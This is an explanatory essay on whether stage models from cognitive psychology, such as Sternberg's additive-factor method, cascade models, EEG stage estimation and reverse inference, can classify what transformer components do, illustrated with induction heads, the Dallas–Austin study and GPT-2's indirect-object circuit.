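# Using stage models from cognitive psychology to classify what transformers do

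## Transformer components, interventions and the idea of a processing stage

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one piece of a word at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Engineers design the training procedure, but training determines what each part of the network does, and interpretability researchers try to find that out afterwards. Some classify the parts using categories from human psychology, such as recall, identification, reasoning and expression. Others measure what a part does before naming it. The psychological categories usually come with a stage model, which describes a task as a series of distinct operations, each passing its result to the next.

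Take the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A person who completes it might describe the work as a few steps: reading the words, recalling that Dallas is in Texas, reasoning that the sentence must therefore be about the capital of Texas, and answering "Austin". (Strictly, there is a second act of recall in there, for the name of the capital, so even the everyday version does not run in a straight line.)

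Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this sentence to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, and it also produced "Austin". In arithmetic terms, the model has a list of numbers for each piece of the sentence, each layer in a stack adds something to every list, and a last step turns the final list into a probability for each possible next word. This description and the earlier description in steps can both be true, but it is unclear whether those steps correspond to anything in the arithmetic.

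### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. From then on, each token position has its own residual stream, the running sum of vectors at that position. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation.

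*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Two sorts of component do the adding. Attention heads transfer information between positions: a head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of the vectors it finds there, in proportion to the weights. Later positions are out of reach. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position by itself. Leaving out a normalisation step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer in a form equivalent to this:

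$$m_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}$$

$$x'_i = m_i + \mathrm{MLP}(m_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ as it enters the layer, and $x'_i$ is the vector as it leaves. The number $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when it updates position $i$. The matrix $W^{h}$, which training fixes, separately determines what the head copies and in what form. The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. One common interpretation is that the first matrix detects patterns and the second stores the vectors to add when a pattern matches, like a memory lookup.

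After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(x^{L}_{n} W_U)$$

where $n$ is the last position. For a second token, the model appends the first one to the text and runs again.

The layers always run in the same order, but each layer processes all the positions together, so the model never takes in the first half of a sentence before the second. The order of processing therefore follows depth rather than time. Each position is also limited in what it can receive, because no information reaches it from later positions. In the Dallas sentence, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so its position can never receive anything from the city's name. The model can combine the two only at "Dallas" or at the final "is". This constraint comes from the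 architecture and has no counterpart in human reading.

### The induction head

The best-known component in this literature is the induction head, which continues the sequence "A B ... A" with "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where these heads make "sat" more likely as the next word.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of "sat" now carries the information "preceded by cat". At the second "cat", the later head gives high weight to positions whose preceding token matches the current one. It therefore attends to "sat", copies it, and raises its score. Models with a single layer have no induction heads because the second head depends on the first head's output.

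For large models, where tracing the weights in this way is much harder, Olsson and colleagues define the induction head by a test. They give the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that the model can't rely on memorised facts about which words tend to follow which. The name came from an analogy with inductive reasoning, in which someone who has seen B follow A expects B to follow A again.

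Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in prediction that comes with longer text in small models without MLP layers, but their evidence for large models was correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later supplied some of the missing causal evidence with removal experiments in larger models. It reports scoring every head for prefix matching and removing the top 1% and then the top 3%, and concludes that the heads are essential when a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The matching there is "fuzzy", meaning that tokens can match if they are similar.

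### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could collect the activations at a few thousand city names, train a probe to predict each city's state, and test it on cities that were not in the training data. If the probe succeeds, the state is decodable, meaning that a tool can read it from the activation. The probe may have learned the task by itself, so researchers also train a second probe on randomised labels for comparison.

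Even a perfect probing score would not show that the model uses the information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples. A good enough apparatus might manage this, but that would not mean the pond represents the word. On the account they adopt, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probing tests only the first condition.

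The logit lens needs no training. It applies the final unembedding to an earlier layer, computing $\mathrm{softmax}(x^{\ell}_{i} W_U)$ for some $\ell < L$, and lists the tokens closest to that layer's activation. Lincroft and colleagues count it among the observational techniques, which read an activation without altering it, and they caution that it does not show what the model uses. The method also relies on intermediate layers keeping information in much the same format as the last one, which looks like a poor assumption for early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compares the logit lens with the tuned lens, which adds a trained translation step for each layer. The top guesses of early layers are mostly very common tokens under the tuned lens but mostly rarer ones under the logit lens, so the layer at which a "guessing" stage appears to start would depend on the lens used.

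Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model to translate activations into words. They take an activation from one run and insert it into a second run on another prompt, for instance in place of X in "Tell me facts about X", and the second run generates text from there. They followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers this way. Early readouts were about Great Britain, later ones about the Great Depression, and only the ones after that about Alexander. The second run receives nothing else from the original sentence, so its output depends on that one activation and the remaining computation.

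The remaining computation can make the result misleading. If an activation for "Dallas" is inserted into "The state that contains X is", the second run may produce "Texas" itself, even if the first run never did. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On six sets of factual questions about subjects such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64% on average from the text alone and 38% through Patchscopes. When the second model contained information that the first lacked, the descriptions often reflected that information.

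Researchers have to change a model's internal workings to find out what it uses. In an ablation, they suppress a component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then see what the model can no longer do. This can overstate or understate the component's importance. Setting an output to zero may put later layers into states that never occur in normal operation, which makes the damage look worse than it should. Other components sometimes compensate for the suppressed one, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss as self-repair, so an attention head that normally performs a function can appear unnecessary. Millière and Buckner add that networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons, each of which serves several concepts, so damaging one spot disrupts more than one function.

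Activation patching is more specific. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the prompts. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, because the test can detect only information that differs between them.

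Lindsey and colleagues went about the Dallas sentence in a similar spirit. They trained a more readable stand-in for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up of units called features that often respond to one recognisable concept, and grouped the features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they intervened in the original model:

- Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and left "say a capital" largely unaffected.
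- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Replacing "Texas" with "California" features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, made the model answer "Sacramento".

The swap is evidence that the model uses its representation of Texas, whereas a probe could have shown only that Texas is decodable. The conclusion is limited, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to "Austin" operating alongside the two-step route, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

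### What "stage" asserts

Saying that the model has stages implies several claims. The Dallas result supports some of them more strongly than others, so it doesn't prove that the model has stages.

1. *Separate operations.* The task divides into operations that an experimenter can disturb one at a time.
2. *Fixed order.* One operation always comes before another.
3. *Separate locations.* Each operation has its own heads or layers.
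4. *Correspondence with a human stage.* The operation matches one that people go through on the same task.

The inhibition experiments support the view that the operations are separate, but the evidence about their order is mixed. The model has to find Texas before Austin on the two-step route, yet identifying the state and registering that the sentence calls for a capital look like parallel branches, since blocking either leaves the other mostly intact. A strict sequence of read, recall, reason and answer would not predict that.

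Two heads in the same layer have different locations but run simultaneously, so a difference in location doesn't imply a difference in order. Locations may not match operations either. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that single heads take part in unrelated functions and that some representations span several layers. They conclude that neither heads nor layers are natural units for decomposing a network. A model might therefore perform distinct operations that don't each have their own location.

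The two attention heads behind induction perform distinct operations in a forced order and at distinct locations, but only an analogy connects them to human reasoning. Sharkey and colleagues mention a starker case, a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. People might do this with simple carries, but the transformer learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Conversely, a model could go through human-like steps that are each spread across most of its layers.

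A processing stage is defined by when something happens during a task, whereas a module for a subject area is defined by what the task is about. If ablating a group of heads ruins answers about rivers, borders and capitals but spares answers about chemistry, that suggests a geography module. If ablation instead ruins every answer that depends on stored knowledge, whatever the topic, but spares answers given in the prompt, the heads look more like a recall stage, though someone would still have to show when they act. The labels in the Dallas study are of both kinds, since "Texas" names a topic and "say a capital" comes closer to naming a step.

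### Two ways to sort components

A cognitive taxonomy classifies a model's components by functions named in human psychology. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups heads under knowledge recalling, in-context identification, latent reasoning and expression preparation, but denies that the four follow a fixed linear order. A mechanism-first taxonomy classifies components by what researchers measure them doing and names the groups afterwards. Some researchers apply the same approach to whole layers, dividing a model by depth according to what happens when they delete or swap layers.

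Sharkey and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between two research strategies. Reverse engineering starts from components and "identifies the roles of network components", while concept-based work starts from a list of concepts and "identifies network components for given roles".

The name of a class does not reliably show whether the taxonomy starts from mechanisms or from roles. "Induction" refers to reasoning, but induction heads belong to a mechanism-first taxonomy, because a head that fails the test on repeated random tokens is excluded however much its behaviour resembles inference. Membership in a class called "recall" depends on someone's judgement that what a head does amounts to recalling. That judgement may well be right, but a search that starts from a role will nearly always find some component that fits it best, even in a network that does not divide its work that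 way.

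## How psychologists test whether mental stages exist

Psychologists ran the same risk with people, and for a long time they had much less evidence. They could record what someone answered and how long the answer took, but they couldn't look inside the head for an operation that fitted the name "recall". The oldest tests for stages are methods for extracting more information from those response times.

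### Subtracting one task from another

In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders proposed timing a mental operation by subtraction. Suppose a person presses a key whenever a light comes on, and takes 220 milliseconds (ms) on average. In a second task the light may be red or green, each colour has its own key, and the average is 300 ms. If the second task consists of everything in the first plus telling the colours apart and choosing a key, the extra operations take 80 ms.

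The arithmetic works only if adding the new operations doesn't change the old ones. This assumption, called pure insertion, could easily fail here. Someone who knows which key to press can have a finger ready before the light comes on, but someone who has to choose can't, so the press itself may take longer in the harder task. Some of the 80 ms would then come from the slower press rather than from choosing.

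The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes a check that needs four tasks: a basic one, one that adds operation B, one that adds operation C, and one that adds both. Under pure insertion, B should take the same extra time whether or not C is there:

$$RT_{BC} - RT_{C} = RT_{B} - RT_{0}$$

Michael Posner and Marcus Raichle suggested a check for brain-activity data that uses three tasks, each adding an operation to the one before. The increase in activity from the first task to the third has to equal the sum of the two smaller increases. Sternberg points out that this is true of any three numbers, so a check with only three tasks can't test whether the stages exist.

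### Slowing one task in two ways

Sternberg introduced his own alternative, the additive-factor method, in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The experimenter keeps the task the same and makes it harder in two ways, separately and together. For example, people might take 400 ms to see a digit and press the matching key. Smudging the digit might add 50 ms, and rearranging the keys might add 80 ms. The experimenter learns about the stages from how much time the two changes add when combined.

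| Average time | Usual keys | Rearranged keys |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 400 ms | 480 ms |
| Smudged digit | 450 ms | 530 ms suggests separate stages; 580 ms suggests a shared one |

If identifying the digit and choosing the key are separate stages, the smudge lengthens only the identification. By the time the person starts choosing a key, the digit is as clear to them as it would have been without the smudge, so the new arrangement still adds 80 ms and the total delay is 130 ms. If both difficulties affect the same operation, each can make the other worse, so a combined delay of 180 ms would suggest that they do.

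In symbols, let $F$ be the quality of the digit and $G$ the arrangement of the keys, with 1 for the easy version and 2 for the hard one. If stage A takes time $T_A$ and stage B takes time $T_B$, then

$$RT(F,G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G)$$

and the effect of changing both factors is

$$RT(F_2,G_2) - RT(F_1,G_1) = [T_A(F_2) - T_A(F_1)] + [T_B(G_2) - T_B(G_1)]$$

The key assumption, which Sternberg calls selective influence, is that $F$ affects only process A's duration, $T_A$, and $G$ affects only process B's duration, $T_B$. The result holds for average times even if the two durations are correlated. It also doesn't require pure insertion, because neither manipulation is supposed to add or remove an operation. The experimenter has to make sure of this. If the smudge led people to start guessing, the experiment would be comparing two different processes.

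Sternberg gives a real example from a sleep experiment that Sanders, Wijnen and van Arkel published in 1982. Sixteen people responded to intact or degraded stimuli, using familiar or unfamiliar pairings of stimulus and response, both after normal sleep and when short of sleep. An unfamiliar pairing added about the same amount of time regardless of sleep or stimulus quality. But lack of sleep added 17 ms when the stimulus was intact and 98 ms when it was degraded. By the additive-factor logic, lack of sleep slows the identification of a stimulus but not the choice of a response. Other researchers, who had compared performance across many whole tasks, concluded that sleepiness impairs all cognition. Sternberg explains the conflict by suggesting that every measurable task may involve some perception.

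The method extends to more than two stages. *Timing the Brain* (2005) describes how Stanislas Dehaene divided the judgement of whether a digit is above or below five into four stages: identifying the digit, comparing it with five, selecting a response and checking for errors. Writing "three" instead of "3" affected identification, choosing a digit close to five affected comparison, and the hand used to respond affected response selection. Dehaene examined error checking by comparing correct trials with mistaken ones. All these effects were additive.

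Additivity is the absence of an interaction, and a small or noisy experiment will often miss an interaction that exists. Sternberg therefore wants researchers to work out how large a departure from additivity their data could have detected, rather than assume there is none because they didn't find one. He also thinks experiments can support a division into modules but can't rule one out, because the researcher may have picked the wrong factors.

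### Additive times without separate stages

If mental stages are separate and each experimental factor affects only one of them (selective influence), the factors' effects on reaction time are additive. But additive effects don't prove that the stages are separate, because something else might also produce them.

In 1979 James McClelland proposed such an alternative, the cascade model. In a discrete stage model, each stage finishes its work before it passes on a result. In a cascade, as *Reading Aloud* (2017) describes it, activation flows to the next process as soon as any is available. All the processes are soon running at once, and later ones keep adjusting as their input changes. McClelland nevertheless found that factors affecting the rates of two different processes should have additive effects on reaction time, while factors affecting the rate of the same process would tend to interact.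 Sternberg had taken this same pattern as a sign of stages, so additive effects can't by themselves distinguish discrete stages from a cascade.

The cascade still contains distinct processes, but Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive Factors Do Not Imply Discrete Processing Stages*, argued that additive times need not involve separate processes at all. They used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may itself name a colour. In an earlier experiment, they had varied how pale the ink was and whether the word matched the colour, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The effects of these two factors on naming time were additive, which would ordinarily suggest one stage for perceiving the colour and another for dealing with the conflict.

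Stafford and Gurney then took an existing neural-network model of the task and built versions with and without discrete stages, so they knew which architecture had produced which times. *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour* (2012), a post on Stafford's blog idiolect, reports that a version with stages and a version that processed everything continuously and in parallel could both reproduce the additive pattern. Both could also produce non-additive times with no change to their architecture.

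Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replied that he had never held that additivity implies stages. It *supports* a two-part hypothesis, stages plus selective influence, in the way that any successful prediction supports a theory. Where several models make the same prediction, researchers have to find another on which they differ. He and Seth Roberts had done this in 1993. If the durations of two stages are independent, their variances add as well as their averages:

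$$\mathrm{Var}(T_A + T_B) = \mathrm{Var}(T_A) + \mathrm{Var}(T_B)$$

Selective factors should then have additive effects on the variance of reaction times too. Roberts and Sternberg compared variances and whole distributions from several experiments, and the results favoured the stage model over the cascade model.

Sternberg also argued that the single-process simulation was not additive. If it were, a contradictory word would add the same amount of time over a neutral one however pale the ink was. In the simulation, the extra time was 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units, from the palest ink to the strongest. He found the model implausible too, because in it, pale ink slowed word reading as much as colour perception. In a related experiment, people named the colour of a patch while a white word appeared elsewhere, so the strength of the colour could not have affected the word's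 legibility. The results were similar.

Sternberg accepts that additivity isn't proof, so there is no real disagreement about the logic. His figures do weaken the counterexample, which looks additive only over the middle of the range. If he is also right that every other known alternative depends on distinct processes with selective influence, then additive times are better evidence that two operations are separate than that one finishes before the other starts.

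His reply also separates a stage from the processor that carries it out. A box in a diagram often stands for a processor, and the same processor can serve in two stages. For example, a reader might identify a letter, see the rest of the word, and then use the same letter-perception processor to revise the first impression.

### Estimating stages from brain signals

Reaction time gives only the total time that all the stages take. In *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016), Anderson, Zhang and colleagues tried to time the individual stages with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. Twenty people memorised pairs of words and then judged whether test pairs were ones they had studied. Some of the false pairs recombined studied words, and others used only new words.

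EEG researchers usually average many trials, but averaging blurs any event whose timing varies between trials. Anderson and colleagues analysed single trials instead. They assumed that every stage after the first begins with a "bump", a 50 ms peak of voltage with a characteristic pattern across the scalp. The pattern is the same on every trial, but the gaps between bumps vary. They estimated both the patterns and the gaps using a hidden semi-Markov model, a statistical model that takes into account all the ways of placing a given number of bumps in a trial.

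Adding bumps always improves the fit to existing data, so the researchers fitted the model to 19 people at a time and tested how well it predicted the twentieth. A model with five bumps, and therefore six stages, predicted 17 of the 20 people better than any model with fewer bumps. The kind of word pair reliably affected only the lengths of the fourth and fifth stages. Anderson and colleagues used an existing computational model of the task to interpret these stages as memory retrieval and decision. They determined the number of stages mostly from the signal before naming them, much as in a mechanism-first taxonomy.

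However, the count depended partly on theory. A sixth bump improved the prediction for 15 of the 20 people. Anderson and colleagues kept five, partly because a five-bump version based on their computational model predicted even better, and partly because the extra bump seemed to absorb a sustained signal that the method could not represent. By their estimate, the bumps account for only about 5% of the variance in the EEG. The method can also produce results that its users don't expect. When applied to another laboratory's short-term memory task, it placed the effect of having more items to remember in the decision stage, while their computational model had placed it in retrieval.

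In *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025) used a later form of the method on 26 people who judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The difference in contrast stayed the same while the overall contrast varied. Higher overall contrast shortened the intervals associated with seeing the patches and lengthened those associated with deciding between them. These effects partly cancel in the total reaction time, so dividing it into intervals made them easier to see. Weindel and colleagues also concluded that the hand begins to respond before the decision is over, which doesn't fit a strict sequence of seeing, deciding and acting.

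They acknowledge that the method assumes the events are sequential and that each occurs on every trial. It estimates a time for an event even on a trial where the event didn't happen. It can therefore help a researcher choose between five stages and six, but it is poorly suited to testing whether people go through a sequence at all.

### Double dissociation

Psychologists also use brain injuries to separate mental operations. If an injury impairs one task and spares another, the tasks may depend on different processes, or the impaired task may just be harder, so that any damage affects it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to region A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to region B does the reverse. Difficulty alone can't easily explain both results.

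A double dissociation has the same form as selective influence, with two effects and two absences of effect, but it concerns whole tasks. Suppose one patient can read but can't recognise faces, and another can recognise faces but can't read. The processes behind reading and face recognition must differ somewhere. Comparing the two patients tells us very little about the steps within reading, and nothing about their order.

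Sternberg cites an argument by Dunn and Kirsner that even inferring that processes are separate requires each injury to affect only one of the processes in question and each task to depend on only one of them. Researchers can rarely be confident of either condition, because they are trying to discover how injuries, processes and tasks are related.

Researchers also disagree about whether double dissociations require modules. In 1995 Plaut argued that damage to an artificial network without modules could produce them, and Bullinaria and Chater argued that this happens only in relatively small networks. If Bullinaria and Chater are right, a double dissociation found by masking attention heads in a language model would be stronger evidence of modules, because language models are very large. However, none of these researchers was writing about transformers.

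### From activity back to a mental process

The simplest brain imaging studies give people a known task and record which regions are active during it. In *Can Cognitive Processes Be Inferred from Neuroimaging Data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack examined the opposite step, which he called reverse inference: concluding that a mental process took place because a region associated with it was active. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the region is active without that process, and researchers can calculate it with Bayes' rule.

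Suppose a component is active in 80% of trials that involve recall and in 40% of trials that don't, and that 20% of all trials involve recall. Then

$$P(\text{recall} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The component is active in 160 of the 200 recall trials and in 320 of the 800 other trials. Anyone who infers recall from its activity will be wrong two times out of three, even though the component is twice as likely to be active during recall.

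This probability depends heavily on how selective the component is. If it were active in only 5% of the other trials, the probability would rise from a third to four fifths. This is one reason why imaging researchers use localizers, comparisons designed to find selectively responding regions. The probability also depends on how many trials involve recall. If half of them did, it would be two thirds for the original component. A label such as "recall region" can therefore look much better founded in an experiment full of memory questions than in ordinary life.

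Even a perfectly selective region might contribute nothing to recall. Sternberg notes that changes in brain activity across tasks are only correlational evidence, because the activity may not be necessary for the task. Lesion studies avoid this problem because researchers can observe how damage to a region affects performance.

### What transfers to a transformer

An experimenter can suppress or replace any component of a transformer, restore it exactly, and run the same input again, whereas neuropsychologists mostly have to study whatever injuries their patients already have. The experimenter can also measure the internal effects of an intervention. This comes close to what Sternberg calls a pure measure, which reflects a single process. Reaction time is a composite measure because every stage contributes to it.

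In the Dallas experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, each inhibition weakened one group of features and left the other mostly unchanged, which is the pattern Sternberg recommends for pure measures. By his standards, the change in the other group should be reported as a number with a margin of error. He would also want a condition the experiment lacked, with the "Dallas" and "capital" features inhibited together, to see whether each effect stays the same size when the other is present.

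An intervention on one component isn't necessarily a selective influence on one process, because everything downstream receives the altered result. Sternberg handles this by distinguishing an operation from the information it operates on. In an induction circuit, for example, removing the earlier head stops the later head from finding the right token. The later head can still match and copy, but it has nothing useful to match. An experimenter could confirm this by patching in the missing information from a normal run.

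Reaction time has no good counterpart in transformers. A model makes one forward pass through its layers to produce each token, and it uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. Running time depends on the hardware and the length of the text, so it would reveal little about a slow retrieval or a difficult choice. Models that write out their reasoning use more tokens on some problems than on others, but each extra token takes another complete pass, so counting tokens does not help divide the work within a pass into stages.

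A researcher could try the additive-factor method on the model's answers instead, by ablating two components separately and together. The result may then depend on whether the effects are measured in scores or probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible and the correct one leads by 3 points in the scores that go into the softmax, which gives it a probability of 95%. Each ablation takes 2 points off the lead. One ablation lowers the probability to 73%, and both together lower it to 27%. The effects are additive in the scores, but in the probabilities the joint loss is 68 percentage points, while the separate losses add up to only 44. Someone who looked only at probabilities might infer that the two components share a stage, when the softmax function caused the apparent interaction.

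Additive scores wouldn't indicate a sequence either. Reaction times add up in a stage model because one operation follows another, but scores can add up in a transformer because components add their outputs to the same residual stream. Two heads in the same layer, which run in parallel, can do that as well as two heads in different layers.

A person who is slow to remember something can put off the decision that depends on it, but a transformer's fixed depth rules out this kind of delay. If an intermediate result reaches the residual stream only after the layers that could have used it, the model can't return to those layers within the same pass.

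## The four-stage scheme for attention heads

Zheng and colleagues built the cognitive taxonomy mentioned earlier by surveying published research on attention heads; they ran no experiments. They sorted nearly forty types of head that other researchers had named into four stages of human problem solving. Checking their scheme therefore means going back to the original experiments to see whether each head's behavior matches its assigned stage.

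### The stages and their place in the model

Zheng and colleagues define the four stages for people, then apply them to attention heads by analogy. A person solving a problem recalls relevant knowledge, takes in the wording and meaning of the problem, combines this with the recalled knowledge to reach a conclusion, and puts the conclusion into words.

| Stage | What the heads do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
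| Knowledge Recalling | Bring in knowledge learned in training | Memory heads retrieve stored attributes of something named in the prompt |
| In-Context Identification | Pick out structure, grammar and meaning in the prompt | Retrieval heads find a detail in a long text; subword merge heads join the fragments of a split word |
| Latent Reasoning | Combine information and draw conclusions | Induction heads continue a repeated pattern; successor heads go from one number in a series to the next |
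| Expression Preparation | Turn the result into output | Coherence heads keep the answer in the user's language |

They also describe a general progression from recall in earlier layers to expression in later ones, though they allow for exceptions. In a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small, they call layers 1 to 4 shallow, 5 to 8 middle and 9 to 12 deep. They place memory heads in shallow or middle layers and the other recall heads in middle layers. Four of their five types of expression head are deep, and the fifth is middle or deep.

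### What the scheme took from psychology

One source of the scheme is the object-attribute-relation (OAR) model, by Yingxu Wang of the University of Calgary. In *The OAR Model for Knowledge Representation* (2006), Wang proposed that the brain represents knowledge by the connections between neurons rather than by the neurons themselves. In *The OAR Model of Neural Informatics for Internal Knowledge Representation* (2007), he developed this into a formal account of what long-term memory contains. The model describes how the brain organises knowledge, so it doesn't by itself provide any stages.

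The steps come from a theory of problem solving that Wang and Chiew based on the model in 2010. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, the solver identifies the objects in the problem and their attributes, searches memory for possible goals and ways of reaching them, and evaluates the results. If none is good enough, the solver searches again.

The other main source is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), developed mostly by the psychologist John Anderson, who also led the EEG study of memory described earlier. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes that researchers use to build working models of particular tasks. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes its main parts. Perception delivers information to working memory, which also holds the current goal. Procedural memory contains if-then rules, and on each cycle it applies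 one rule whose conditions match the contents of working memory. A rule can start the retrieval of a fact from declarative memory or an action through the motor system. In models of human behaviour, choosing and applying a rule takes about 50 ms.

Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, works through the sum 36 + 23. One rule sets the goal of going through the columns, a second selects the right-hand column, and a third adds 6 and 3 and writes 9. The second rule then selects the next column, the third writes 5, and two more rules detect that the work is finished. Someone who has memorised single-digit sums recalls one in each column, so recalling and writing alternate. Laird explains that complex thought comes from a sequence of these cycles, without any extra module for planning or language, and there is no separate component for reasoning either.

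The four stages only partly match the components of ACT-R. Recall corresponds fairly well to declarative memory, identification to perception, and expression to the motor system. But the scheme assigns reasoning to one group of heads, Latent Reasoning, whereas in ACT-R it results from the whole cycle. Procedural memory, which determines what happens next in ACT-R, has no clear counterpart among the four stages.

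Zheng and colleagues also changed the order of the stages, writing that people "first need to recall" relevant knowledge. In both of their sources, recall requires some information about the problem. Wang and Chiew's solver identifies the problem before searching memory, and an ACT-R model can't retrieve a fact without a cue in working memory. The same must be true of a memory head, which can't retrieve facts about Dallas until the model has processed the mention of Dallas in the prompt.

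ACT-R also has equations, and the four-stage scheme has none. In the version that Whitehill describes, a stored fact $i$ has an activation

$$A_i(t) = B_i(t) + \sum_j w_j s_{ij}$$

where $B_i(t)$ is its base activation, which rises with use, $w_j$ is the importance of item $j$ in the current situation, and $s_{ij}$ is the strength of its association with the fact. Anderson interprets activation as the log-odds that a rule will use the fact. An activation of 0 would mean a 50% chance, and an activation of 2 would mean 88%.

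Whitehill complains that Anderson never shows that the equation produces log-odds, and that publications on ACT-R contradict one another, so the theory is less exact than it looks. But *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) explains that researchers can give people and an ACT-R model the same experiment and compare the results. The model can fail that comparison, whereas the names of the four stages don't yield any numbers to compare with measurements.

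### How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object

Zheng and colleagues use a task called indirect object identification to illustrate how the stages work together. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already analysed this task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In a typical example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to do this is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

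Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. In 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small scored "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points before the softmax. They looked for the heads responsible for this lead with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
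2. Choose a head and a destination for its output, such as the final scores or a later head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace what the head contributes directly to that destination with its contribution from the other sentence. Other heads still receive its normal output.
4. Measure how much the lead of "Mary" shrinks.

If the lead shrinks a lot, that connection carried information about which name to choose. Wang and colleagues started with the final scores and worked backwards through the model.

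**Name mover heads.** Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the lead. The first number is the layer, counting from 0, and the second is the head. From the last position, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. These heads therefore copy names in general.

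The four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, control where the name movers attend. The S stands for "subject", which is John here. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection between the two groups, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John", which the S-inhibition heads normally prevent.

**Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads** supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first "John". Duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John" from the second. Induction heads get the same information using previous token heads, which mark the token after the first "John" as following that name.

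Wang and colleagues tested whether the information was a position. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different position information. This reduced the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. So the induction heads here mostly pass on a position rather than a prediction of the next token.

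Negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. Backup name mover heads take over when the name movers are missing, so removing all three name movers cut the lead by only 5%.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When all heads outside the circuit were replaced by their average outputs, GPT-2 small kept 87% of the lead. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, a second "Mary" should cause errors, and this prediction held. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra name was "John".

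The explanation is incomplete, though. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found gaps as large as 3.09 points. They also didn't analyse the MLP layers, and the model couldn't do the task without those after the first.

### The same task in four stages

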